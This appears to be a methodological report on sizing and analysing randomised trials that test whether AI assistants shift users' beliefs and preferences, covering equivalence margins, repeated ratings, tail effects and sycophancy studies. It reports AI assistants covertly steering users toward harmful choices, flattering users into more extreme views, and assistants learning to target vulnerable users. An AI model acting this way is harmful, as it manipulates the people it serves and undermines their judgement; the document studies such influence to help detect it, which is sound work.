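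Researchers should also ask people how confident they are in each answer, with a simple follow-up such as "How sure are you of that answer?" Someone who says a heat pump would save £200 a year may have worked it out or may have no idea, and the number alone doesn't show which. Similarly, someone may give a probability of 50% because they know the evidence well and find it evenly balanced, or because they know little about it. An assistant might change how sure people are of an estimate without changing the estimate itself. Naveed and Fain saw roughly this when their accuracy-first model made people less sure of their opinions.

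### What the first rating does to the second

Asking the same question twice could distort the second answer in either direction. People like to appear consistent, so they may stay close to their first answer even if the conversation changed their mind. Or they may take the repeated question as an invitation to change their answer. Some will assume that nobody would ask for the same information twice, so the researcher must now want to know what they thought of the argument.

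Researchers can instead ask only after the conversation. Random assignment makes the groups' starting beliefs equal on average, so the difference between their final ratings is an unbiased estimate of the difference the assistants made. But beliefs vary far more between people than they change within one person over ten minutes, and without a first rating, all of that variation adds noise to the estimate.

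*Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects* (Clifford, Sheagley and Piston, 2021) reported six studies in which asking twice tended to give the same results as asking once, with much more precision. *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications* (Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler, 2025) tested this on a larger scale, with 13,163 American adults who each took part in six short experiments on political attitudes. The researchers asked each person the question once in two randomly chosen experiments and twice in the other four. Asking twice shrank the measured effects by 20% on average (95% confidence interval 11.5% to 28.5%), but it also cut the standard error, the usual measure of an estimate's imprecision, roughly in half.

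Jordan and colleagues still recommend asking twice in most cases. To show why, they simulated trials with a true effect of 0.2 standard deviations and applied the 20% shrinkage. With about 400 people, asking once detected the effect in 52% of trials, and asking twice detected it in 89%. The estimates from asking twice were also closer to the truth on average, despite the bias. At about 1,600 people, the two designs were equally accurate. An effect half as large needs four times as many people for the same relative precision, so for an effect of 0.1 standard deviations the break-even point would be around 6,400 people.

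Most researchers want to detect an effect, though, while someone testing a path-specific assistant often hopes to show there isn't one. The shrinkage is then more dangerous, because it makes the assistant more likely to pass. A real push of 2.5 points would appear as 2.0 on average, or as 1.8 if the shrinkage is at the upper end of its confidence interval. A developer who wants to rule out a push of 2.5 points should therefore rule out a measured difference of about 1.8.

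McDonald and Hanmer found the opposite distortion. In two surveys of about 2,000 people each, some participants read one argument before answering, while others answered first and then again after each of two arguments.

| Argument | Change in support, asked once | Change in support, asked repeatedly |
|---|---|---|
| Residents of Washington, D.C. pay federal taxes (for statehood) | +5.6 points | +9.5 points |
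| D.C. has elected corrupt officials (against statehood) | −2.2 points | −9.2 points |
| Negotiating drug prices could limit access to new drugs (against negotiation) | −23 points | −51 points |

Only the last difference between the designs was clearly larger than chance would produce. After reading the same argument, 72% of participants supported negotiation in one design and 42% in the other.

Jordan and colleagues found that repeating a question shrinks measured effects, while McDonald and Hanmer found that it inflates them. The teams' different comparisons are a more likely explanation than the spacing of the questions. McDonald and Hanmer compared people's later answers with their own first answers, so whatever the repeated question did by itself counted as part of the argument's effect. Where Jordan and colleagues compared separate groups, both groups answered twice, so much of that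 influence would have cancelled out. Spacing also differed, because McDonald and Hanmer asked again straight after each argument. But when Jordan and colleagues varied the distance between the two questions, it hardly mattered, and if anything the shrinkage grew slightly with distance.

If this is right, asking for ratings before and after the conversation is reasonably safe when every group gives both, but unsafe for measuring one assistant alone. With an active control, the effect of asking beforehand may not cancel completely, because people who have just chatted about gardening have no new arguments for revising an answer about heat pumps. People who discussed heat pumps with the default assistant do have new arguments, so they are a better comparison.

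In a conversation, unlike in these survey experiments, the participant helps to choose the topic. Someone who has just rated "a heat pump would cut my heating bill" may go on to ask the assistant whether it would. To limit this, the tester can mix the important statements with a dozen others and put some unrelated questions between the first rating and the conversation. Jordan and colleagues recommend such distractors when there is space for them. The first rating could also come days earlier in a separate survey, but Jordan and colleagues' surveys mostly took five to ten minutes, so they provide no evidence on whether a longer gap helps.

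To check directly whether asking for a first rating distorts the results, researchers can skip that rating for a random part of every group. Psychologists call this the Solomon four-group design. If the difference between two assistants is about the same with and without a first rating, the rating did not distort it much. This check would reveal a distortion like the one in the drug-price survey, but it would almost certainly miss a 20% shrinkage of a 2-point effect, which is only 0.4 points.

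The tester must also decide whether to remind people of their first answer. Wu and colleagues marked it on the slider when participants gave their second rating. The mark prevents accidental changes by people who have forgotten their first rating, but it could strengthen both their wish to be consistent and their sense that they are being invited to revise. Their study had no group without the mark, so it can't show which of these two effects is stronger. The tester should make the same choice for all groups.

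People's own reports of whether they changed their minds are poor evidence, though they are simpler to collect than ratings before and after. Jordan and colleagues asked people who had just rated their view twice whether it had changed. Of those whose rating had changed, half said their view had stayed the same, and another 11% reported a change in the opposite direction.

### Keeping the sign

Some researchers average the size of belief shifts and ignore their direction, because they count a change either way as influence. That average is nearly meaningless without a comparison group.

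Suppose that nothing happens in the conversation at all. People's second answers still differ from their first, because nobody places a slider in exactly the same spot twice. Let these differences follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of σ = 10 points. The signed changes average out to zero. The absolute changes can't, since none of them is negative, and their average is

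E|*D*| = σ · √(2/π) ≈ 10 · 0.80 ≈ 8 points.

If random error gives the differences between users' before and after answers a standard deviation of 10 points, we would expect a report that "users' beliefs moved by an average of 8 points" even if the assistant had no influence. If each answer separately had a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the differences would have a standard deviation of about 14, and the average absolute change would be about 11.

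Subtracting the same figure for a control group removes this floor, but the measure is still insensitive. The table shows the results if the assistant pushes everyone in the same direction and the noise is unchanged.

| True push | Average signed change | Average absolute change |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 8.0 |
| 2 | 2 | 8.1 |
| 5 | 5 | 9.0 |
| 10 | 10 | 11.7 |

A 2-point push raises the average absolute change by less than 0.2 points, so a trial would need a very large number of participants to detect the increase.

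People have good reason to be tempted to drop the sign, because changes in opposite directions can cancel out. An assistant that agrees with everyone might raise the ratings given by people who like heat pumps by 6 points and lower those given by people who dislike them by 6. If the two groups are equally large, the average signed change is zero. The average absolute change would reflect the effect, but only weakly, at about 9.4 instead of 8.

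A better solution is to keep the sign and define it by the direction in which the tester expects the push. Wu and colleagues did this with a simple formula. They let *a* be +1 if the AI's response supported the statement and −1 if it opposed it, and calculated

belief shift = *a* · (second rating − first rating),

so that a positive number always means a move towards the AI's position. For a reversal test, *a* would be the direction that the reward favors. For an assistant suspected of flattery, *a* would be +1 for people who started above 50 and −1 for those who started below. The usual drift of extreme ratings back towards the middle would partly conceal the flattery, so the tester has to make the same calculation for the default assistant's users and compare. In every case, the tester should fix *a* before looking at the results.

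Using the signed measure, Wu and colleagues also found that people moved away from the AI's position in 19.3% of cases, which the size of the change alone would not have shown. Some of these people had misunderstood the AI's position, and the figure fell to 12.2% when the researchers used the position each participant thought the AI had taken. They could make this correction only because they had asked participants what the AI's position was, which takes one extra question ("Did the assistant think this was true?").

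### Paying people for accurate beliefs

People don't always report what they believe. They may not bother to think, or they may give the answer that suits their political side. Economists often deal with this by paying for accuracy. For this to work, people must expect to earn the most by answering honestly.

The standard example is the quadratic scoring rule. A participant reports a probability *r* that a statement is true. Let *x* be 1 if it turns out to be true and 0 if it turns out to be false. The participant starts with a fixed sum and loses (*x* − *r*)² of it. Someone whose real belief is *p* then expects to lose

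*p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*r* − *p*)².

Only the last term depends on the report, and it is smallest when *r* equals *p*. For a true belief of 0.7:

- reporting 0.7 gives an expected loss of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21
- reporting 0.9 gives an expected loss of 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25

With £1 at stake, exaggerating by 20 points costs 4p on average, which few people would notice. The rule also relies on people caring only about the average payment. A cautious person with a belief of 0.7 might report 0.5, which always pays 75p, instead of answering honestly and getting either 91p or 51p.

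The binarized scoring rule is meant to fix this. It uses the same formula, but the score sets the chance of winning a fixed prize, so in theory even a cautious person does best by being honest. In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) tested the rule on students who knew the right answer, because they had been told the probability that a hidden urn was the red one, for example 80%, before being asked to report how likely it was. In the 80% example, an honest report gave an 84% chance of winning $8, and a report of 70% gave an 83% chance.

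In the experiment, students who saw exactly how each report would affect their chances of winning gave more false reports than students who didn't, and their false reports leaned towards the middle of the scale. *Belief Elicitation* (2020), an earlier working paper on the same question by the same three economists, put the error rate with full information above 40% and found that only 15% of participants consistently told the truth. Students probably shaded their reports as insurance. Reporting a 70% chance that the urn is red, instead of 80%, lowers the chance of winning from 96% to 91% if the urn is red but raises it from 36% to 51% if it is blue.

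This bias can erase a real difference between groups. Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment in which men were more overconfident than women about their rank in a competition. They found the gap only when participants didn't see the payment figures. The same bias could shrink a difference in beliefs in a trial of assistants. If everyone's report moves a fifth of the way towards 50, a 5-point difference between the users of two assistants shrinks to 4 points, and the trial becomes a little easier to pass.

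Haaland and colleagues recommend telling participants that honest answers are in their best interest and keeping the payment formula behind a link. In their review of earlier experiments, paying for accurate answers often narrowed the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers about facts such as the unemployment rate, but it made little difference to beliefs outside politics. For online trials, *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?* summarises a comparison by Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon in which elaborate payment rules did not always produce better data than simple unpaid questions. However, Burdea and Woon found in a separate study that less-educated participants were more accurate under complex incentives, perhaps because the money made them try harder.

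Researchers can't pay participants for accuracy on many of the beliefs that matter here, such as "heat pumps are a good thing" or "my friend treated me unfairly", because these have no right answer that a researcher could check. They can pay for accuracy on related facts, such as the typical running cost of a heat pump, but participants can look those up, in which case the trial measures their search skills. Payment may also change the conversation, since it gives participants a reason to press the assistant for the answer. Wu and colleagues paid a bonus for accuracy on factual claims but not on opinions, so any difference between the two in their results could come partly from the money.

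### Preferences

Measuring changes in what users want requires different questions from measuring changes in what they believe. Economists usually explain a choice by what people prefer, what they believe, and what they can afford or are able to do. If a man buys a heat pump after talking to an assistant, we can't tell from the purchase alone whether he came to care more about the climate, came to believe that heat pumps are cheap to run, or found out about a grant.

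To isolate the preference, the tester can fix the other factors in the question: "Suppose that a heat pump and a gas boiler cost the same to buy and to run, and heat the house equally well. Which would you rather have?" A series of these paired choices at different prices shows how much more someone would pay for the option they prefer, without asking them to put a number on a feeling. But people fill in what the question leaves out. Someone who suspects that heat pumps are noisy will let that affect their answer unless the question also mentions noise.

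In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people imaginary situations with four possible responses, one good and three harmful, and asked them to rate these options before and after a conversation with an AI assistant. The assistant was either neutral or instructed to steer them covertly towards a harmful option. In the emotional situations, such as a conflict with someone close, 42.3% of decisions moved to a harmful option after talking to the manipulative assistant, compared with 12.8% after talking to the neutral one. Because participants rated all four options, the researchers could see ratings rise for the option the assistant was covertly promoting and fall for the good one.

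The same participants would have been poor judges of whether the assistant had manipulated them. In the emotional situations, 86.4% of those with the manipulative assistant found it helpful, compared with 87.1% of those with the neutral one, and only 8.1% of those with the manipulative assistant mentioned signs of a hidden motive.

All of these choices were hypothetical, which protected the participants but also meant that a bad choice had no consequences for them. Stated preferences can differ from real behavior. People can say they would pay more for green heating without spending anything, and saying so makes a good impression, while real purchases depend on savings, habit and whether the landlord agrees. Haaland and colleagues cite research by Hainmueller and others in which hypothetical choices predicted real behavior well, but researchers need to check this for each topic.

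Researchers can measure willingness to pay with real money. In a common procedure, the participant names the highest price they would pay for an item, and the researcher then draws a price at random. If the drawn price is at or below the named price, the participant buys the item at the drawn price; otherwise, they don't buy it. The named price affects whether they buy the item but not how much they pay, so they gain nothing by misstating it. People can misunderstand this rule, as they can scoring rules, so they need practice rounds with a cheap item.

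Donations are easier to explain. The tester asks each person to divide £5 between two charities with opposing aims, once before the conversation and once after, and tells them that a random draw will decide which division is paid out. Both choices therefore have real stakes, and the difference between them measures the shift in preference in pounds. Haaland and colleagues also describe using anonymous petitions and records of real-life behavior, such as whether people accept a job or repay a debt. Google DeepMind's manipulation trials also included behavioral tasks as well as questions about beliefs.

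Most real actions happen only once, so testers have no first measurement to subtract and must rely on random assignment and larger groups. Measuring actions can also miss changes in opinion. Hardly anyone replaces a heating system in the week after a chat, so sales could be equal in every group even if opinions had shifted by 5 points. For expensive decisions, testers have a better chance of seeing an effect if they measure a smaller real step, such as booking a free home survey.

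## Sizing and analysing a randomised trial

A trial large enough to show that an assistant greatly changes users' beliefs or preferences can be far too small to rule out a modest effect.

In an example trial, one group talks to the path-specific assistant and another to the default assistant. Everyone rates the statement "a heat pump would cut my heating bill" from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The sample sizes below assume that ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points and that people's first and second ratings have a correlation of 0.8. Both figures are invented.

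### Using the first rating

Someone who rates the statement at 80 before the conversation will probably rate it high afterwards too, whichever assistant they get. A regression takes this into account:

*Y*₂ = α + τ · *G* + β · *Y*₁ + ε

Here *Y*₁ and *Y*₂ are a person's first and second ratings, *G* is 1 for users of the path-specific assistant and 0 for users of the default one, and ε is whatever the first rating and the group leave unexplained. The number of interest is τ, the difference between people in the two groups who started from the same rating. The standard deviation of ε is

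25 · √(1 − 0.8²) = 25 · 0.6 = 15 points.

Comparing average belief shifts is equivalent to running the same regression with β fixed at 1. In this example, the regression would estimate β at 0.8, because extreme ratings tend to move back towards the middle. The shifts have a standard deviation of 15.8 points, so comparing them requires about 11% more people than estimating β does. If the correlation between the first and second ratings were below 0.5, subtracting the first rating would give a less precise result than ignoring it.

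Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *The AI's Poker Face*, used a regression of this kind. They asked 616 people in Britain whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough, before and after a spoken conversation with GPT-4o. A control group recorded their own views instead, and their two ratings had a correlation of 0.94. At that correlation, the unexplained standard deviation in the heat-pump trial would be only 8.5 points. But the control group hadn't talked to an assistant, and people respond to conversations in different ways, so the tester should take the correlation from a pilot with real conversations. Frantzi and colleagues also used standard errors that allow the unexplained spread to differ between groups, as it did in their study, and this is a sensible default.

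### Why a non-significant result is not enough

The usual formula for the number of people per group is

*n* = 2 · (*z*₀.₀₂₅ + *z*₀.₂₀)² · σ² / δ² = 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² · 15² / 10² ≈ 36.

The *z* values come from the normal distribution. They limit the chance of a false alarm to 5% and give the trial 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of δ, here 10 points. With these values, 36 people per group are enough.

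Suppose the assistant really shifts users' beliefs by 3 points. With 36 people per group, the standard error of τ is 3.5 points, so about 86% of such trials would give a non-significant result. A developer who took that result to mean "no effect on users' beliefs" would be wrong.

Researchers often mistake a non-significant result for evidence of no effect. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles in one psychology journal, and almost all of them based that conclusion on a non-significant result. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*, still call this one of the most widespread misinterpretations in the scientific literature.

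### The equivalence test

No trial can show that a difference is exactly zero. It can show that the difference is smaller than an equivalence margin, the largest difference that the tester has declared in advance to be too small to matter. The standard method is two one-sided tests. With a margin of 2 points, the tester asks whether the data are surprising if the true difference is +2 or more, and whether they are surprising if it is −2 or less. If the answer is yes both times, at the 5% level, the true difference probably lies between the two limits. In symbols, both of these must hold:

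(τ̂ − 2) / SE < −1.645 and (τ̂ + 2) / SE > 1.645,

where τ̂ is the estimate from the regression and SE is its standard error. Checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −2 and +2 gives the same answer.

If the true difference is zero, the number of people per group for 80% power is

*n* = 2 · (*z*₀.₀₅ + *z*₀.₁₀)² · σ² / Δ² = 2 · (1.645 + 1.282)² · 15² / 2² ≈ 964,

where Δ is the margin. The last *z* uses 10% because the estimate can miss on either side, which splits the 20% chance of failure in two. Without the first rating, σ is 25 and the trial needs 2,677 people per group. The formula is an approximation, but Lakens compares it with exact calculations and the two never differ by more than two people per group.

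| Margin | People per group, with first rating | People per group, without |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 155 | 429 |
| 3 points | 429 | 1,190 |
| 2 points | 964 | 2,677 |
| 1 point | 3,854 | 10,705 |

If only a push in one direction would matter, a single one-sided test is enough, and a margin of 2 requires 696 people per group. But the trial then cannot test for a push in the other direction.

Lakens lists four possible results when researchers run both an ordinary test and an equivalence test. They look like this with a margin of 2 points and, except in the last row, 964 people per group:

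| Difference found | 90% interval | 95% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.4 | −0.7 to +1.5 | −0.9 to +1.7 | Level within the margin |
| +1.2 | +0.1 to +2.3 | −0.1 to +2.5 | Inconclusive |
| +1.8 | +0.7 to +2.9 | +0.5 to +3.1 | A push, possibly larger than the margin |
| +1.0 (4,000 per group) | +0.4 to +1.6 | +0.3 to +1.7 | A real push, smaller than the margin |

The figure of 964 is optimistic, because it assumes that the two assistants affect people identically. A path-specific assistant may well have a small side effect. If that effect is 1 point, which is inside the margin, a trial of this size has only a 43% chance of showing equivalence. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 2,783 people per group.

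### Choosing and defending the margin

Almost any assistant will pass if the margin is generous, so the margin must be justified publicly before the data come in. Tomek and colleagues suggest, for instance, asking what the smallest result is that would change practice. Drug regulators have a settled rule for copies of existing medicines. They compare how much of each drug reaches the body, and the 90% confidence interval for the ratio must lie between 0.80 and 1.25. There is no similar agreed standard for beliefs.

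One way to make a margin concrete is to count the people who would change sides. If ratings roughly follow a normal distribution around 50, a 2-point shift moves about 3% of people across the midpoint, or about 32,000 per million users. That number may be acceptable when the topic is heat pumps but too high when it is a vaccine or an election.

The margin should also be well below the influence that the training is supposed to remove. When Hackenburg and colleagues selected replies for their predicted effect on opinions, the open models became 2.3 points more persuasive. If ordinary training had a similar effect, an assistant could keep most of that influence and still be inside a 2-point margin. A margin of half the effect, 1.15 points, would be easier to defend, but it requires about 2,914 people per group. I expect many developers can't afford a trial large enough to support the claim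 they wanted to make.

Medical researchers sometimes set the smallest effect of interest at the smallest change that patients notice. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives the example of back pain, where patients begin to report feeling "slightly better" after a change of 9 mm on a 100 mm scale. This works badly for beliefs, because people are poor judges of whether their own views have changed, and unnoticed influence is part of the worry.

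Others base the margin on the sample size they can recruit. Lakens proposes this as a fallback when theory and practice offer no guide, and *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) takes this approach, setting a margin of 0.28 standard deviations because that was the smallest effect the study could reliably detect. On the heat-pump scale, that would be 7 points. The approach is perverse for a safety test, because a developer who recruits fewer people gets a wider margin. *Changes in social norms during the early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* also found no substantive basis for a margin but chose a conventional small effect, 0.1 standard deviations, which here would be 2.5 points. That margin is still arbitrary, but it doesn't widen when the trial is smaller.

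The margin also has to allow for shrinkage from asking the same question twice. Demand effects, where participants change their answers because they guess what the researcher expects, may also be as large as the margin.

Readers who would have chosen a stricter margin should be able to apply it. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports preregistered equivalence tests in a persuasion trial with 1,500 people, and for this purpose it gives an "observed margin", the smallest margin at which the assistant would have passed. This equals the distance from zero to the further end of the 90% interval. In the first row of the table above, it is 1.5 points.

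### A few users pushed a long way

The analysis so far concerns the average shift, and an assistant can do serious harm without changing the average much. Suppose it moves 2% of its users by 40 points and has no effect on the rest. Among a million users, 20,000 would have their view of the subject more or less replaced, but the average shift would be 0.02 × 40 = 0.8 points, well within the margin. With 964 people per group, this assistant passes the equivalence test about half the time. With 3,000 per group, it passes about 91% of the time, because a larger trial estimates the small average shift more precisely.

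A tail measure counts the users who end up at least 40 points above what their first rating predicts. If the unexplained part of the ratings follows a normal distribution, chance alone puts 0.4% of the default assistant's users above that threshold, compared with 1.4% of the harmful assistant's. In groups of 964, that is about 4 people compared with 13. Detecting the difference with 80% power takes roughly 1,400 people per group, and showing that the two shares agree to within half a percentage point takes about 2,600. These figures are probably too low, because real ratings include more extreme changes than a normal distribution predicts (people misread the scale or drag the slider the wrong way). Asking anyone with an extreme change to confirm their answer helps catch such mistakes.

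A trial needs far fewer participants if we know in advance who might be affected. Suppose a short questionnaire before the conversation identifies a tenth of users as vulnerable, and all the affected people are among them. Then one in five vulnerable users moves by 40 points, and their average shift is 8 points. About 87 vulnerable users per trial arm are enough to detect that. Screening for them is worthwhile because assistants trained on feedback from simulated users have learned to target a vulnerable minority.

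The tester has to name these groups before seeing the results. With twenty candidate traits, one will probably look important by chance. The traits should also be measured before the conversation. In the *Science* version of their work on sycophancy, Cheng and colleagues report that flattering replies had a larger effect on people who thought the adviser objective. But people formed this opinion after reading the reply, and the flattery may have shaped it, so a group based on it no longer gives a fair comparison. In the same experiments, the effect was also larger for people with positive attitudes to AI, which a questionnaire can measure beforehand.

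### Users pushed apart

An assistant that flatters can also pass, because opposite shifts cancel out. Suppose that people who start at 30 move to 20 and an equal number who start at 70 move to 80. Coding each shift by the side on which the person started reveals the 10 points, and a regression does the same job while using the whole scale:

*Y*₂ = α + τ · *G* + β · (*Y*₁ − 50) + γ · *G* · (*Y*₁ − 50) + ε

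The new coefficient γ measures how much the assistant's effect depends on the starting point. For this flatterer, τ is 0 and γ is 0.5, because someone who starts 20 points from the middle ends up 10 points further out than they otherwise would. A negative γ would mean that the assistant brings people's ratings closer together. Subtracting 50 from the first rating makes τ the effect on someone who starts at 50 rather than at 0.

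Haaland and colleagues describe a harmless version of this problem, in which people are told where they stand in the income distribution. Those who had ranked themselves too high lower their estimates and those who had ranked themselves too low raise theirs, so the average barely changes although many people have learned something. Movement in opposite directions therefore isn't by itself a sign of flattery, and the tester needs to know whether people's beliefs moved closer together or further apart.

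The spread of the final ratings is another check. In the example, the two groups of users start 40 points apart and end up 60 points apart. Measuring spread doesn't require a first rating, but it is less sensitive than the coded shift. If the assistant pushes everyone 2 points away from the middle, detecting the coded shift takes about 883 people per group. The standard deviation rises only from 25 to about 26.3, which takes about 3,000 people per group to detect.

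*Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun and Wang, 2025), a small study of attitudes to self-driving cars, suggests that this problem occurs in practice. It found no significant change in people's average attitude after a conversation. Yet an assistant that adapted its position to the user's reinforced the user's original view in 67.9% of cases, compared with 57.1% for one that kept to its own position. With only about 220 participants and several versions of the assistant, that gap could easily be chance.

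### Trials of sycophantic assistants

Larger trials have measured extremity or certainty directly. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people in total. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* (Hedrih, 2026) describes their design. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans discussed gun control with GPT-4o, which was given no special instructions, told to validate their views, or told to question them. A control group talked to the chatbot about cats and dogs. Everyone rated their agreement with gun control, and their certainty, before and after the conversation. In the second experiment, 1,019 people discussed abortion, immigration and healthcare with GPT-5.

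Attitudes became more extreme and more certain after conversations with the sycophantic versions, and less so after conversations with the disagreeable ones. The third experiment, with 1,183 people and three models, separated the effects of facts and validation. One-sided facts caused the change in attitudes, while validation mostly affected how much people enjoyed the chat.

Two experiments now accompany Cheng and colleagues' live-chat experiment on people's own quarrels. In both, participants imagined themselves in a conflict where other readers had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a single reply. One experiment varied how human the reply sounded, and the other varied whether it was said to come from a person or an AI. The table shows the difference between sycophantic and non-sycophantic replies on seven-point scales, with 95% intervals.

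| Experiment | People | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, tone varied | 804 | +2.07 (1.75 to 2.39) | −1.34 (−1.65 to −1.03) |
| Imagined conflict, source varied | 801 | +1.55 (1.21 to 1.88) | −1.04 (−1.36 to −0.71) |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 (0.81 to 1.26) | −0.49 (−0.75 to −0.22) |

These are large effects. One point on a seven-point scale corresponds to about 17 on a scale from 0 to 100. But the non-sycophantic replies disapproved of what the person had done, and there was no neutral group, because people often took neutral replies as approval. So we can't tell from the experiments how much of the difference comes from flattery and how much from criticism.

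*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) did include people who talked to no AI, and its results point the other way. Each of its 1,510 American participants made ten decisions from a set of thirty, such as how much money to give a stranger or how to invest. Before each decision, they stated which way they were leaning. They then either had no chat, chatted for up to four minutes with an ordinary assistant, or chatted with one told to help them feel confident in their leaning.

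The ordinary assistant was sycophantic, with 62% of the considerations it raised favoring the user's leaning. But it moved people who leaned towards a higher answer down by 0.113 standard deviations and people who leaned towards a lower one up by 0.103. The average shift across everyone would have been close to zero, while coding the shifts by leaning showed that the gap between the two sides shrank by 0.216 standard deviations. In a survey of 249 researchers, 82.3% had predicted that the gap would grow.

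With the more sycophantic assistant, 77% of considerations favored the user's leaning, and the gap shrank by only 0.033 standard deviations, which was not significant. The confidence interval is more informative here than the significance test. The standard error was 0.036, so the 90% interval runs from a shrinkage of about 0.09 to a growth of about 0.03. This is good evidence that even the more sycophantic assistant did not push people apart by much, averaged over these tasks.

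Subject matter probably explains part of the disagreement with Rathje and colleagues. People have heard the arguments about abortion many times, whereas someone deciding how to play an unfamiliar economic game may learn something even from a biased adviser. The ordinary assistant made people more accurate on tasks with a right answer. The two teams agree on the mechanism. In Conlon and Schwardmann's data too, the balance of arguments predicted the effect on decisions better than flattery did. Frantzi and colleagues likewise found no association between sycophancy and opinion change, although they observed sycophancy rather than varying it. Screening transcripts for compliments may therefore be a poor way to detect influence.

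This affects the choice of comparison. The more sycophantic assistant looks harmless compared with no chat, but clearly worse than the ordinary assistant, by 0.18 standard deviations. If the path-specific assistant had lost some of the default assistant's moderating effect, only a comparison between those two would reveal it.

### Many topics and several ratings per person

A trial on a single topic, such as heat pumps, supports claims only about that topic. To measure an assistant's influence in general, the tester needs a sample of topics, and the number of topics can matter more than the number of people. Suppose the difference between the two assistants varies across topics with a standard deviation of 2 points. With eight topics, no number of participants gives 80% power to show equivalence within 2 points on average across topics of this kind. With thirty topics, about 1,350 ratings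 per group are enough. Taking the topics from an existing list, as Conlon and Schwardmann did with their tasks, is safest because nobody can then suspect the developer of picking easy ones.

The same arithmetic applies to trained copies of the assistant. A developer that only wants to vouch for the model it is about to release can test just that model. A claim about path-specific training in general requires testing several copies, because copies trained with identical rewards can still differ. If their standard deviation is 1 point, a trial would need about 6,700 participants per group with five copies trained each way, or about 1,700 with ten.

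Having each person discuss several topics saves money. But one person's ratings resemble each other, since some people are more easily persuaded than others, so the analysis has to treat them as a cluster. With *m* ratings per person and a correlation of ρ between their unexplained parts, the trial needs 1 + (*m* − 1) · ρ times as many ratings. For five topics and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 1.8, so the 964 ratings per group become about 1,735, which requires roughly 350 people per group instead of 964. If the analysis ignored the clustering in this example, an assistant whose true effect equals the margin would pass 11% of the time instead of 5%.

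Conlon and Schwardmann gave every participant all three conditions in random order, which removes differences between people from the comparison, and clustered the standard errors by participant. They also checked that the effect was similar in the first five tasks and the last five. I would be more hesitant to use this design in a trial of a path-specific assistant, because if one assistant changes how far people trust chatbots, that change will carry over to their conversations with the next.

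Participants who drop out can hide a push as large as the margin. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) recruited 557 people for an experiment on confidence, and 512 of them gave a final rating. That 8% loss is ordinary, but if 8% of one group leave, and their final ratings would have been 25 points higher than those of the people who stay, the group's measured average is 2 points too low. The tester should report how many people left each group and recalculate the result under pessimistic assumptions about them. People who barely talked to the assistant should stay in the analysis, but the tester should report their number too, because they dilute any push.

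### Many tests

If a trial tests twenty beliefs at the 5% level and there are no real differences, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 64%, assuming the tests are independent. Frantzi and colleagues corrected for this with Holm's method, which compares the smallest of *k* p-values with 0.05/*k*, the next smallest with 0.05/(*k* − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. Cheng and colleagues used a less strict correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the significant results.

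Equivalence tests, by contrast, need no correction for multiple testing if the developer claims success only when every belief passes, because an assistant that pushes even one belief by the full margin has at most a 5% chance of passing them all. However, requiring every belief to pass reduces power. With ten independent beliefs and 80% power for each, a harmless assistant has only an 11% chance of passing them all, and raising that to 80% takes about 1,740 people per group. A developer who instead advertises whichever beliefs passed does need a correction.

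Corrections for multiple comparisons also make real harm harder to detect. For the tail measures and the vulnerable groups, a false alarm leads to another round of testing, while a missed push affects every user of the released assistant. A reasonable plan is to leave those tests uncorrected, say so in advance, and treat any alarm as a reason to run a second trial on that belief or group.

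## Ruling out demand effects and other rival explanations

A large trial can precisely measure a small difference that has little to do with the assistant's influence. Participants may give the rating they think the researcher wants, or follow an extreme first answer with a more moderate one. Writing down their reasons may change their minds. Some leave halfway through, and some let another AI fill in the survey. Any of these can be mistaken for the assistant's influence or hide it.

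| Rival explanation | Sign that reveals it | Design that removes or limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Demand effect | The shift is missing from a later survey that seems unrelated | A disguised follow-up, or the same hint about the study's aim for every group |
| Regression to the mean | People who chatted about something else drift as well | A randomly assigned comparison group |
| Reflection prompted by the questions | Ratings change once people have explained their views, before any reply | The same questions in the same order for everyone |
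| Unequal dropout | More people leave one group than another | Conversations of equal length, and a final rating from people who leave |
| AI-written answers | Pasted or oddly uniform text | Screening before random assignment, and a supervised subgroup |

### A trial that varied the measurement

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tested several of these explanations in two experiments with 2,193 American adults. (Costello also worked on the trial in which GPT-4o argued for and against conspiracy theories.) Each participant wrote down a conspiracy theory they found convincing and their evidence for it. A language model condensed this into one sentence, which the participant rated from 0 ("definitely false") to 100 ("definitely true"). Those who gave a rating of 50 or more then had three rounds of chat with an AI that tried to talk them out of the theory, and rated the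 sentence again.

The first experiment, with 1,290 people and GPT-4, changed one feature of this procedure at a time.

| Version of the procedure | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Standard dialogue | 10.9 |
| Participants learn beforehand that the AI will try to change their mind | 9.1 |
| Participants learn that they will be debating the AI | 11.9 |
| The AI's instructions are to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
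| The AI's replies are about half as long | 13.8 |
| The rated sentence leaves out the participant's own evidence | 13.3 |
| Participants rate the belief before explaining it | 10.3 |
| The AI persuades without facts or reasoning | 3.8 |

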